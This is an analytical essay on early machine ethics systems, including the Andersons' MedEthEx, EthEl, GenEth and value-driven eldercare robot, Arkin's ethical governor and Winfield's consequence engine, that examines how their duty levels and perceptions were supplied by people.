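MedEthEx users answer questions instead of entering bare numbers for duty levels. The interface has a set of questions for each duty, based on what ethicists know about this type of dilemma. Each answer leads to another question, a request for more information or a duty level. Once the interface has filled in the profile, the program checks the differences against the principle and shows the user the preferable action.

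Anderson and colleagues said they began with an adviser system partly because an adviser can prompt a person for the data it needs. Similarly, they chose medicine partly because health workers would probably have the information to judge whether a case involved a duty, and how strongly.

Suppose a doctor enters the case of the man who refuses the antibiotic. The differences between accepting his decision and trying again are -4 for nonmaleficence, -4 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy. The autonomy difference meets the first condition, so the program recommends accepting his decision, although he will probably die.

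Suppose she learns nothing new about the infection or the antibiotic but changes one answer. The patient's brother, who belongs to the same church, has not left the bedside all week, and she decides that the refusal is not fully autonomous. Accepting now scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2, so the difference falls from 3 to 2, and accepting no longer meets any of the four conditions. Trying again has differences of 4, 4 and -2, which meet the third and fourth conditions, so the program recommends trying again.

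This answer matters more than any other. Changing it reverses the verdict for seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the answers about harm and benefit make no difference. Anderson and Anderson described a milder version of the antibiotic case, in which the patient risks complications that are unlikely to be severe, and the verdict is still to accept the refusal.

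To decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, the doctor has to apply three criteria. The patient must sufficiently understand his condition and what will probably happen without treatment. He must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money, and of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears or values that are likely to change.

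Each criterion contains the word "sufficient" or "sufficiently", so the doctor has to decide how much is enough. Most hospital patients are in some pain, and many have a relative with strong opinions. The doctor has to judge when a brother's company becomes pressure, and whether it is irrational for a patient to fear an operation that killed their mother. To say whether a patient's values are likely to change, the doctor has to predict what the patient will care about in a few years, perhaps after knowing them for two days.

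The training stories mostly remove these difficulties, since the reader learns that the rumours are untrue and that the evidence of cancer is clear. The story of the man with the growth on his face is closest to real practice. He says he is resigned to being an outcast, but his doctor is convinced that he is refusing because of depression, and the profile uses the doctor's view. This is consistent with the definition of the autonomy levels, which refers to what the health worker believes. But a doctor who thinks a refusal is foolish may also be quicker to attribute it to fear or depression, and MedEthEx would then support the second attempt she already wanted to make.

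The user therefore makes the moral judgement in the first half of the principle, that the refusal is not fully autonomous, before the program applies the principle. The rest is a small table that a doctor could keep on a card. The questions might still be valuable, since a hurried doctor might not otherwise wonder whether her patient is refusing a drug because he can't afford it. Anderson and colleagues reported no trial of the interface with health workers, so their results don't show how often two doctors would enter the same profile for the same patient.

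### A profile that changes with the clock

EthEl is an acting system. It decides when to remind a patient to take a medicine and, if he refuses, when the refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer, who would usually be a physician. It uses the principle that MedEthEx learned, with reminding or notifying in the place of trying again. Since it can't put a list of questions to a doctor every time it has to decide, the physician answers in advance by entering five things:

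- the time at which the patient should take the medicine
- the maximum harm that could result if he doesn't take it
- the number of hours until that harm would occur
- the maximum good that he could expect from taking it
- the number of hours until he would lose that good

Three of the five inputs are times, which someone who knows the drug and the patient could estimate without making a moral judgement. The other two are grades, such as "some" or "considerable" harm. EthEl calculates the duty levels from these inputs and updates the levels as the hours pass. The scores for reminding the patient rise over time, while those for leaving him alone fall. The system issues a reminder when the principle favours one.

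An invented example shows how the scoring might work. A physician prescribes a patient a tablet to take at nine in the morning. She enters a harm level of 2 (considerable), reached after eight hours without the tablet, and a benefit level of 1 (some), lost after two hours. The example assumes that the levels rise at a steady rate, that leaving the patient alone always scores the exact negative of reminding him, and that reminding him scores -1 for autonomy and leaving him alone scores +1. An hour after the tablet is due, reminding him scores 0.25 for preventing harm and leaving him alone scores -0.25, a difference of 0.5.

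| Time | Difference for harm | Difference for benefit | Difference for autonomy | Preferable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0 | 0 | -2 | Leave him alone |
| 10:00 | 0.5 | 1 | -2 | Leave him alone |
| 11:00 | 1 | 2 | -2 | Both |
| 12:00 | 1.5 | 2 | -2 | Remind him |

The reminder comes just after eleven. Suppose the patient refuses, and the levels for notifying the physician then start from zero and rise at the same rate. The system notifies her just after one o'clock. If she had entered "some" harm instead of "considerable", the first reminder would have come at about one. If she had entered no harm, it would never have come, because the difference for benefit stops at 2 and the principle requires 3.

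The learned conditions produce the odd result at eleven o'clock, when each action is preferable to the other. A difference of exactly 1 for harm meets the third condition in favour of reminding. When the actions are compared in the opposite order, the difference is -1, which meets the second condition in favour of leaving him alone. This never happens in the 18 original cases, where the difference for harm is always even. A programmer could easily add a rule for ties, but levels that change with time can still produce profiles unlike any that the ethicists judged.

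This design cleverly allows a system to act with very little perception. A physician makes the moral judgements once, when she writes the prescription, and after that the system needs only a clock and a way to know whether the patient has taken the tablet. The weakness is that the clock measures only how late the dose is. If the patient has been vomiting since breakfast, the tablet might do him less good than the physician expected, but his profile would stay the same until she changed her entries.

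None of the five inputs concerns the patient's reasons for refusing. The Andersons assumed that the patient was adult and competent, yet the 2006 principle never allows anyone to challenge a fully autonomous refusal. The difference for autonomy would be -3, which fails every condition however great the harm. A robot that follows this principle can therefore remind a patient who has refused, or report him, only if it treats his refusal as less than fully autonomous. In MedEthEx, a doctor who has met the patient makes this judgement, whereas EthEl's designers had in effect made it beforehand for every patient.

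*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) accordingly states the principle for the robot without the condition about full autonomy. The robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare. MedEthEx would advise a doctor to accept the refusal of the man with religious objections to medicine, but a robot following the 2010 wording would report him. That may be right for a robot, since a message to a physician is a mild intrusion, and she can then ask him why he refused and make the judgement about autonomy that the robot's inputs left out.

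### The Nao demonstration

The robot was Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. AZoRobotics, a trade news site, said it walks on tabletops and can grasp objects such as pill bottles. According to Anderson and Anderson, it could find a patient who needed a reminder, walk over, bring the medicine, talk with the patient and e-mail the overseer. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

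Nao had to locate the patient and respond to what he said, which a program that receives typed answers does not have to do. But the duty levels still came from the physician's five entries and the time that had passed. Nao's sensors gave it no information about how much harm a missed dose would do, or whether the patient was confused, frightened or in pain. If he had said that the tablets made him dizzy, he would have given a reason relevant to both harm and autonomy, but none of the five inputs could record it.

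The Andersons presented this work as a proof of concept in a limited domain, with one type of dilemma, three duties and two possible actions. They set aside the gathering of information from the start. They also acknowledged that they had assumed a particular set of duties and a narrow range of levels, and they planned to drop these assumptions. Within these limits, the work succeeded in showing that a program can extract a usable principle from a few judged cases, and that a robot can use such a principle to time its reminders.

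The same defence limits what the success shows about the content of ethical rules. The Andersons chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields, and they held that machines should not act on their own where ethicists disagree. The rule gave good verdicts in a field chosen partly for that agreement. The content of the rules might have caused trouble much sooner in business or law, where the Andersons expected less agreement.

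*Robot Be Good* also describes how a full version of EthEl might spend a typical day in a home for the elderly. The robot makes its rounds, takes requests from the residents and gives each new task its initial duty levels. When a distressed resident asks it to find a nurse, it puts this ahead of its other errands because ignoring her distress would violate the duty to prevent harm. In another scene, two residents want the television remote, and the robot hands it to the one who did not get to watch her favourite programme the day before.

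The Andersons wrote that such a robot would need a more complicated ethical principle but that the general approach would be the same. The robot would also have to work out for itself what the physician supplied for Nao. Before it could apply any principle and decide to fetch the nurse, it would have to recognise from a voice or a face that the resident was in distress, and judge whether ignoring her should be rated -1 or -2.

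## Features named by ethicists and sensors mapped by hand: GenEth and the value-driven robot

After EthEl, the Andersons wrote GenEth, a program that helps an ethicist work out which features and levels are needed to describe situations in a given field. With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, they also built an eldercare robot that gets its duty levels from sensor readings instead of a physician's entries. The ethicist uses GenEth before any machine has to act, and the robot is then limited to the features and levels the ethicist chose.

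### A vocabulary that starts empty

MedEthEx came with three duties and fixed ranges of levels. GenEth starts with no duties at all and gets them from the cases an ethicist enters. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, defined its building blocks as follows:

- A feature, such as harm, comes with a whole number that shows how far the action has it (positive) or lacks it (negative).
- A duty is always to maximise or minimise one feature, and it has a duty level as before.
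- An action is a list of duty levels and nothing else.
- A case compares two actions, one of which ethicists consider preferable. GenEth stores the differences, which are the preferable action's levels minus the other's.
- A principle is a set of conditions, as in MedEthEx, each of which sets minimums for the differences.

The Andersons illustrated this with assisted driving. A driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take control or leave the driver in charge. In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another, clear lane, so the car should leave the driver in charge. In Case 2, the driver has been going in and out of the lane with nothing in the way, so the car should take control.

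| Case | Action | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take control | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| 1 | Leave the driver in charge | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| 2 | Take control | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| 2 | Leave the driver in charge | 1 | -1 | 1 |

In Case 1, subtracting the levels for taking control from those for leaving the driver in charge gives (0, 0, 2). In Case 2, where taking control is preferable, the subtraction goes the other way and gives (0, 2, -2).

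GenEth learns much as MedEthEx did. It starts with a principle that allows everything and tightens it until it excludes the reversed cases. Here the differences can range from -2 to 2, so the minimums start at (-2, -2, -2). The reverse of Case 1 is (0, 0, -2), and raising the minimum for autonomy to -1 excludes it. After one case, an action is preferable if it is no more than 1 worse for the driver's autonomy.

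This gives the wrong answer in Case 2, where taking control is 2 worse for autonomy. GenEth tightens the first condition and adds another, so that an action is now preferable if at least one of these holds:

- It is no more than 1 worse for staying in lane and no more than 1 worse for autonomy.
- It is at least 1 better for staying in lane.

Under this rule, the car takes control if that would keep it in its lane better, and otherwise leaves the driver alone. Two judged examples are enough to produce the rule, and anyone can check it against them.

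The levels also depend on an assumption about what the car would do. In Case 1, taking control scores -1 for staying in lane, so whoever coded the case assumed that the car would change lanes too. If the coder had assumed that the car would brake and stay in its lane, taking control would have scored 1, 1 and -1, and all six numbers would be the same as in Case 2, where the correct answer is the opposite.

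### A hospital in the navigation system

In Case 3, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital, and the car's GPS is set to a hospital. Leaving the driver in charge scores 1 for autonomy, -1 for keeping to the speed limit and 1 for preventing imminent harm to people. Taking control scores the opposite on each. The correct action is to leave the driver in charge.

The principle from the first two cases already gave this answer, so GenEth left the principle unchanged. But Case 3 added two features to the program's vocabulary for describing driving, the speed limit and imminent harm, because the ethicist named them.

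A car can get its destination from the navigation system, but no instrument can detect whether a passenger is in danger, so the destination has to serve as evidence of an emergency. Somebody has to decide that this evidence is good enough. That is a moral judgement as well as a technical one, because it means accepting some risk of excusing drivers who have no emergency and stopping drivers who do.

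The verdict of the principle that GenEth learned from all six published driving cases can depend on whether the car detects an emergency. One of the principle's conditions favours an action that scores at least 1 higher than the alternative on keeping to the speed limit and no more than 1 lower on preventing imminent harm. In Case 3, taking control scores 2 higher on the speed limit but 2 lower on preventing harm, so it fails the condition. Suppose a man whose wife has collapsed drives to the hospital by a route he knows and never enters the address in the GPS. The car has no sign of an emergency, so both actions score 0 on preventing harm. Taking control now meets the condition and leaving him in control meets none, so the car takes over and slows down. The car would, however, let a nurse speed to her shift if she had entered the hospital's address.

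Case 4 needs more from the sensors. A driver who is alone starts to brake for a bale of hay, but a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly, and the driver can't change lanes. The car would have to recognise the obstacle as hay, since in Case 6 it is a person. The Andersons stipulated that the system could determine all of this, but said that the capabilities in their driving example were just beyond the technology of the time.

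The Andersons treat time and probability as "meta-features" that affect the values of features, and think they probably belong in the components that find those values. Their utilitarian program included probability in its formula, but GenEth's format has no place for it. Preventing harm therefore scores 1 in Case 3 whether nine in ten speeding drivers with a hospital destination have an emergency or only one in ten. Whoever writes the component that assigns this score has to decide how likely an emergency must be to justify a 1.

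### Contradictions as a way to find features

GenEth's most original part deals with selecting features. When an ethicist enters two cases with the same profile but different verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction and offers three remedies: changing one of the verdicts, adding a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widening the scale of an existing feature.

In *GENETH*, a separate paper on the same program, Anderson and Anderson worked through this process for a system that must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient does not take a medicine. The table gives the levels for notifying, and the levels for not notifying are the opposite.

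| Situation | Correct action | Benefit | Autonomy | What the ethicist changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit; the patient doesn't want the medicine | Do not notify | 1 | -1 | Nothing |
| Considerable benefit; the patient doesn't want it | Notify | 1 | -1 | Raised benefit to 2 |
| Small benefit; the patient refuses to respond at all | Notify | 1 | -1 | Added interaction, at 1 |

The second and third situations each contradicted the first. For the second, the ethicist decided the scale for benefit was too coarse. A wider scale would not have helped with the third, because the benefit was as small as before. The ethicist decided that the patient's silence mattered instead, and named a new feature, interaction. Neither the original MedEthEx principle nor its three duties had covered interaction.

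GenEth can work out from the numbers that a feature is missing, but it relies on the ethicist to supply the feature and to correct the duties it proposes. When the ethicist first entered benefit, the correct action was the one without it, so GenEth proposed a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejected this, and GenEth proposed maximising it instead. Nothing entered so far could make leaving the patient alone the better choice, so GenEth prompted for another feature, and the ethicist supplied autonomy.

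This partly solves the selecting problem. Truth-Teller's coders and SIROCCO's transcribers could leave out a relevant fact, and nothing in the program would reveal the gap. With GenEth, an omission can be detected, and the ethicist has to explain why two similar cases should be treated differently. Anderson and Anderson also argued that the format can show where ethicists disagree. They may see different features in a case, rate them differently or give them different weight. The first is a disagreement about selecting, the second is about grading, and only the third is about the rule.

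The method finds a gap only if somebody enters two cases that clash. For example, if the case of the nurse late for her shift had the same levels as Case 3 but the ethicist thought the car should slow her down, GenEth would report a contradiction. The ethicist might then score preventing harm at 0 for the nurse, or add a feature for whether the emergency is real. Either change would repair the vocabulary, but the car's only evidence would still be the destination, which is the same in both cases. Better features can make sensing harder, because the machine has to detect a distinction its designers had previously ignored.

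This repair cannot happen on the road, because GenEth needs two cases and a verdict on each to find a contradiction. A car that meets the nurse has only one case, and it is still trying to compute the verdict. It codes her like the driver in Case 3, applies the principle and lets her speed. The project's website, Machine Ethics, gives the four steps of the Andersons' method as consensus, abstraction, integration and deployment. Features come from the cases on which ethicists agree, and deployment means putting the principle into a system. The steps do not include recognising the features in a new scene.

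### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons evaluated GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test," which compared a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's choice in the same dilemma. The test adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's, which avoids having to define intelligence.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) matched the system's. The project's own ethicist agreed with the system on every question, and the other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven. At least three of the five agreed with the system on each question. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma used in MedEthEx.

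Two features of the design make the result look better. One respondent was the project's own ethicist, who had helped to produce the principles, and without that person's answers the agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions also came from the cases used for training. The system was almost certain to give the project's answer on those, so the outside ethicists' agreement showed that they shared the project's judgements. Only the remaining 11 or so questions tested whether the principles extend to new cases.

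The project described every case twice, as duty levels for the system and in prose for the ethicists. In one question, the only information was that the driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit. Another repeated the bale of hay case without the vehicle close behind or the blocked lanes. This was a better test than MedEthEx's, in which the system and the ethicists judged the same profile. An ethicist reading prose might notice something the duty levels left out and answer differently, so the test could expose a poor description as well as a poor principle.

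The comparison recorded only whether the answers matched, so it could not show whether a disagreement came from the principle or from the selection of features. The Andersons thought the result would improve if they reworded the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved", which suggests they suspected a difference in selection. Rewording would be a sensible check, because if the ethicists then agreed with the system, the principle was probably sound and they had previously read different features into the prose. But pointing out the features also means selecting them for the ethicists.

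The test provides some evidence that the rules were sound. Four outside ethicists usually agreed with the verdicts on cases that the project had prepared, while guessing between two actions would have matched their answers only about half the time. But the fields tested were ones where agreement was easier to reach. The Andersons argued that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

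### Ten perceptions and a table of duty levels

A system needs current duty levels each time it chooses an action. Anderson and Anderson wrote in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that a machine could compute feature values from data entered at the start, sense them, or ask a user for them. The robot they built with Berenz uses a simpler method than the care-home robot they had imagined. It chooses among duty levels derived from a short list of true-or-false statements.

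Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out the procedure formally. From its sensors and the data entered at the start, the robot determines whether each of ten perceptions is true:

- The battery is low.
- The battery is full.
- It is time for a medicine.
- The robot has reminded the patient.
- The patient has refused the medicine.
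- The patient has not moved for a long time.
- The robot has tried to engage the patient.
- The patient is not interacting with the robot.
- The robot has warned the patient.
- The patient has ignored the warning.

A decision tree, a branching series of tests, uses these ten values to give each of six actions a level on each of seven duties. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take a medicine, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for a task. The principle then ranks the actions, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one.

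In Liao and colleagues' worked example, the robot is fully charged, it is time for a medicine, and the patient has refused it after a reminder. The other six perceptions are false. The table omits the duties to minimise non-interaction and to prevent persistent immobility, which score 0 for every action.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
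|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Remind | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 | -2 |
| Seek task | 0 | -1 | -1 | 1 | 0 |

Warning and notifying differ only in autonomy, where warning is 1 better. One of the learned principle's ten conditions favours an action that is at most 1 worse for readiness and no worse for any other duty, so warning beats notifying. Compared with seeking a task, warning is 2 better for harm, 1 better for readiness, 2 worse for doing good and 1 worse for autonomy. Another condition allows a loss of 2 for doing good and any loss of autonomy if the action is at least 1 better for harm, so warning also beats seeking a task. The full ranking is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind.

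The levels change with the situation. Slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, include another table in which every action scores 0 for harm, and reminding scores 1 for honouring commitments and ranks first. In the table above, another reminder after the refusal scores -1 for honouring commitments and ranks last.

Detecting is now automatic, since nobody enters duty levels while the robot is working. The selecting and grading happened earlier, when the project's ethicist developed the seven duties with GenEth and supplied examples of situations with their duty levels. A program derived the decision tree from those examples, so nobody had to write a level for every situation by hand, but the tree's moral content still came from one person's examples. In a situation that no example covered, the tree extends the pattern, and the robot may act on a level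 that no ethicist considered.

### What the ten values leave out

None of the ten perceptions concerns what the medicine is for. Suppose the patient in the example has refused a vitamin, and the correct harm level is 0 in every row. Seeking a task then scores 2 higher than warning on doing good, 1 higher on autonomy and 1 lower on readiness. This meets a condition that requires a gain of at least 1 on doing good and allows a loss of up to 3 on readiness. Seeking a task also beats the other four actions, so the robot should leave the patient alone.

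If the patient has refused a heart drug, the original levels are more appropriate and the robot should warn him. But the ten values are the same for the vitamin and the heart drug, so the tree gives both patients the same levels. A doctor could partly make up for this by changing the reminder schedule, for example by setting no reminders for the vitamin. EthEl had only five inputs, but they included the physician's estimate of how much harm a missed dose could do. The later robot can act in far more ways, but the description in its formal model doesn't include that estimate.

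Ten true-or-false values allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions. Some of these can't occur. A battery is never both low and fully charged, for example, which alone rules out a quarter of them. The number is small enough that a team could inspect the robot's choice for every possible description before the robot works with residents. The team could also store these choices in a list, and the robot would then behave exactly as before without using a duty or a principle while it worked.

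Moor required an explicit ethical agent to identify ethical information as well as process it. This robot identifies facts such as a low battery or a refusal, and the tree determines their ethical significance. The argument for keeping the principle in the robot is that a stored list contains no reasons. Liao and colleagues wanted the robot to be able to justify its choice, for example by citing the duty levels and the condition that made warning preferable to notifying. Such a justification would explain the final step, but not why the values were -1 and -2.

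Liao and colleagues also considered whether the robot's perceptions were reliable. The existing robot treated them as facts, so if it registered a battery as both low and fully charged, its ethical reasoning would not reveal the conflict. They proposed that the robot first reason about the perceptions themselves. In their example, a low reading counts against a full one, but a full reading counts against a low one only if the battery is working normally. Because the robot also perceives that the battery is abnormal, it accepts that the battery is low.

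This catches readings that contradict each other if somebody has written a rule linking them. It helps less when a perception is wrong but consistent with the rest. If the robot mishears a patient and records a refusal, the other nine values could all be correct without revealing the error.

### The simulated and the physical robot

In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) implemented the approach in a simulated robot and in a physical Nao, the same model used in the EthEl demonstration. This time the Nao had to weigh its own upkeep against the patient's needs, and it could respond to immobility and silence as well as missed medicine. The two versions showed that a robot can use a learned principle to choose among several kinds of behaviour as circumstances change, without a person describing each new situation.

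Seeing the robot work is not enough to tell how accurate its descriptions are. A nurse in the room could check them by independently recording the same ten values and comparing the two sets. The battery readings would probably match. Refusals would be harder to judge, because people rarely answer a reminder with a plain yes or no.

In the Andersons' imagined care home, a resident who is busy talking tells the robot he will take his medicine later. The robot accepts the postponement and adjusts the profile of the task. The value-driven robot has no perception for postponement among its ten, so it has to record his answer as either a refusal or no refusal. If it is fully charged and records a refusal, its description of the situation matches the worked example, and it interrupts his conversation to warn him that it will notify the overseer.

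## Robots in prepared worlds: the ethical governor, the consequence engine and HERA

The Andersons' value-driven robot used only ten true-or-false values. Other robots would need facts that are harder to establish, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender, where a person will be standing in ten seconds, or what an old man will do if he believes a lie. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots, Alan Winfield's consequence engine, and HERA, a software library by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, all reason from such facts. In their published tests and examples, the people who set up the scene supplied most of the facts.

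### The ethical governor

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the governor around 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out, and it blocks any use of force that would break the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement. The name comes from the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

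The rules take the form of logical constraints. A prohibition forbids force under certain conditions, and an obligation requires it. One prohibition, for example, applies if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data and information about the mission into true-or-false statements about the robot and the target.
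2. It checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks the obligations and blocks the attack if none of them requires force.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least damage to bystanders and buildings. If even that is too much for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

To do this, the governor needs to know:

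- whether the target is a combatant, and how certain the identification is
- whether an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, since he then no longer counts as a combatant
- whether the target is inside the area where the mission permits force
- whether a hospital, a religious building or another protected site is nearby
- how important the target is militarily, on a scale from 1 to 5
- how many people and buildings each possible strike would harm

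Commanders can mark the permitted area on a map before the mission and decide how important each kind of target is. But nobody can know in advance whether a particular man will surrender, so the robot would have to work that out by watching him.

### What the simulator supplied

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulator, with an unmanned aircraft flying over two zones where it had permission to attack. One zone contained a cemetery, and the other contained a hospital and an apartment building. The team set the aircraft's controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an unlawful strike.

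In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy troops attending a funeral in the cemetery. The governor received statements that the target was inside the zone, that the aircraft had identified it, that it was a gathering of troops and that it was near a cultural landmark. The last statement triggered the prohibition, and the governor blocked the attack.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between the hospital, the apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied, and one obligation required the aircraft to attack enemy convoys. The governor rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital and found another that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It accepted this because the rules allowed a low level of collateral damage for a target of that importance.

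The governor followed its constraints in both scenarios. But they fixed the positions of the protected buildings, and the simulated aircraft identified the troops, the convoy and the taxi without difficulty. Arkin's team pointed out that the weapon statistics and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical. Nobody in either scenario tried to surrender, and no civilian looked like a soldier.

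The funeral scenario also shows how little information about a scene the rules may use. The governor prohibited an attack on the mourners because they were standing in a cemetery, and none of the statements Arkin's team listed mentioned a funeral. If the same troops had buried their comrade in an open field, this prohibition would not have applied.

A missing fact can also either prevent an attack or allow one that should be forbidden. The governor allows an attack only if it has a statement that the robot has identified the target, so a failure to identify anyone prevents the attack. But a prohibition applies only if the governor has a statement that triggers it. If the map omits a village clinic and the sensors do not recognise it, the governor presumably has no statement that the target is near a medical facility, and it could permit a strike that its own rules forbid.

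### Telling combatants from civilians

An obvious objection to Arkin's design is that it leaves out the unsolved part of the problem. A programmer can write a rule against attacking civilians in one line, but even an experienced soldier may be unable to tell whether it applies to a man in ordinary clothes with a rifle over his shoulder. Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* lists whether a soldier is surrendering among the facts that such systems take for granted.

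Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, and he acknowledged that even people find it hard in the confusion of battle. He expected robots to eventually do it better. Once a robot could identify things accurately, the governor was supposed to give it a basis for acting ethically on that information.

The design also makes some allowance for doubt. The robot's perception system must assign a certainty to each identification, and the robot may not attack if that certainty is below a threshold set before the mission. It could instead move to get a better view. This is an advantage over a frightened soldier, who might shoot in a situation where a robot can wait.

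However, someone has to choose the threshold. Suppose it is 95 per cent and the robot's certainties are accurate. Of every twenty people it identifies as combatants with exactly that certainty, one will be a civilian. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would reduce this to one in a hundred, but the robot would let more real combatants go. Choosing between these figures is a moral judgement about how many mistaken killings are acceptable. The certainties might also be wrong. A system trained mainly on pictures of soldiers could be 98 per cent certain that a farmer out shooting rabbits is a combatant.

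Arkin's reply therefore works as a defence of the governor as one component of a future robot. But the simulations provide no evidence about whether anyone can build the component that identifies people.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the architecture, and that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback". He also wanted to apply the idea outside war. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) argued that eldercare robots and robot nannies also need to keep to moral standards, and Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that his laboratory had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. Few of the facts that matter at a bedside have a fixed location that could be marked on a map, as a commander can mark the boundary of a combat zone.

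### The consequence engine

Arkin tested his governor in simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put even limited moral principles into physical robots. These were the Andersons' Nao of 2010 and Winfield's own work at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

Winfield's robot contains what he calls a consequence engine, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each possible next action and scores how dangerous the outcome would be for the robot and for anyone nearby, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) illustrates this with a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground.

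| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the ethical rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it goes ahead and to the right, accepting a minor collision to keep the person out of the hole. The result resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Winfield and colleagues did not claim that an ethicist would accept such a robot as ethical in any formal sense.

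Winfield chose consequences over duties or virtues partly because, as he pointed out in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows an ethics of duty or virtue. But the simulation only predicts physical events, such as a robot touching a person at a certain spot. Somebody still has to decide that this event scores 4 and a fall scores 10.

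### A hole that was not there

The team ran the experiments with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H played the person. H drove straight ahead and had no information about the hole, but it used infrared sensors to turn away from obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

The hole was a virtual square with sides of 60 centimetres. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) wrote: "We just 'tell' the A-robot where the hole is." A was also given H's position. Each robot wore a hat with reflective spheres, which a tracking system located, and A received the positions through what the team called a virtual sensor. A used its infrared sensors only to avoid obstacles at short range.

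The simulation ran on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi. It restarted every half second and ran about 600 times faster than real time, which allowed about 300 seconds of simulated time per round. Each action was simulated for ten seconds, so the engine could compare about 30 actions, each a move to a point on a grid around the hole and A's destination. The engine assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. This was nearly true, and the frequent restarts corrected small errors.

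| Trial | Robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone | A avoided the hole in every run |
| 2 | A and H | A saved H in every run |
| 3 | A, H and a second stand-in, H2 | In 33 runs, A saved both robots 3 times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times |

In the last trial, H and H2 started at the same distance from the hole and headed straight for it. A usually had time to save one of them. When Winfield studied the videos of the failures, he saw A start towards one robot, turn towards the other almost immediately, and lose too much time to reach either. A's successes depended a good deal on chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so sometimes the engine detected danger to one of them first and A reached it before the other could divert A.

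The team chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two. They thought ethicists should write such a rule, and they wanted to see what the robot would do in an evenly balanced dilemma.

These failures suggest that description was not the only obstacle. A had almost perfect information about where everyone was and what would happen next, yet it saved nobody in 14 of 33 runs because its decision procedure was inadequate. But this fault looks easy to fix. If A had kept going towards whichever robot it approached first, it would probably have saved at least one in most runs, and presumably no ethicist would prefer that it saved none.

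### Harm as a position on the floor

Grading was easy in these experiments because any robot inside the square counted as having fallen in. The engine could determine whether H was in danger from H's predicted coordinates alone. The exact scores also mattered little. In the example with the four actions, a collision could score anything from 0 to 9 for the person without changing the robot's choice.

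Selecting was just as easy, because the arena contained nothing else to select. The markings on the floor were left over from robot football and were irrelevant by design.

Suppose the same robot works in a care home where a cleaner has just mopped part of a corridor. A nurse in rubber-soled shoes and a resident with a walking frame are both about to cross the wet patch. Their predicted positions are the same, but the correct danger score might be 1 for the nurse and 8 for the resident. To assign those scores, the robot would have to recognise the shoes and the frame and know how each affects the risk of slipping.

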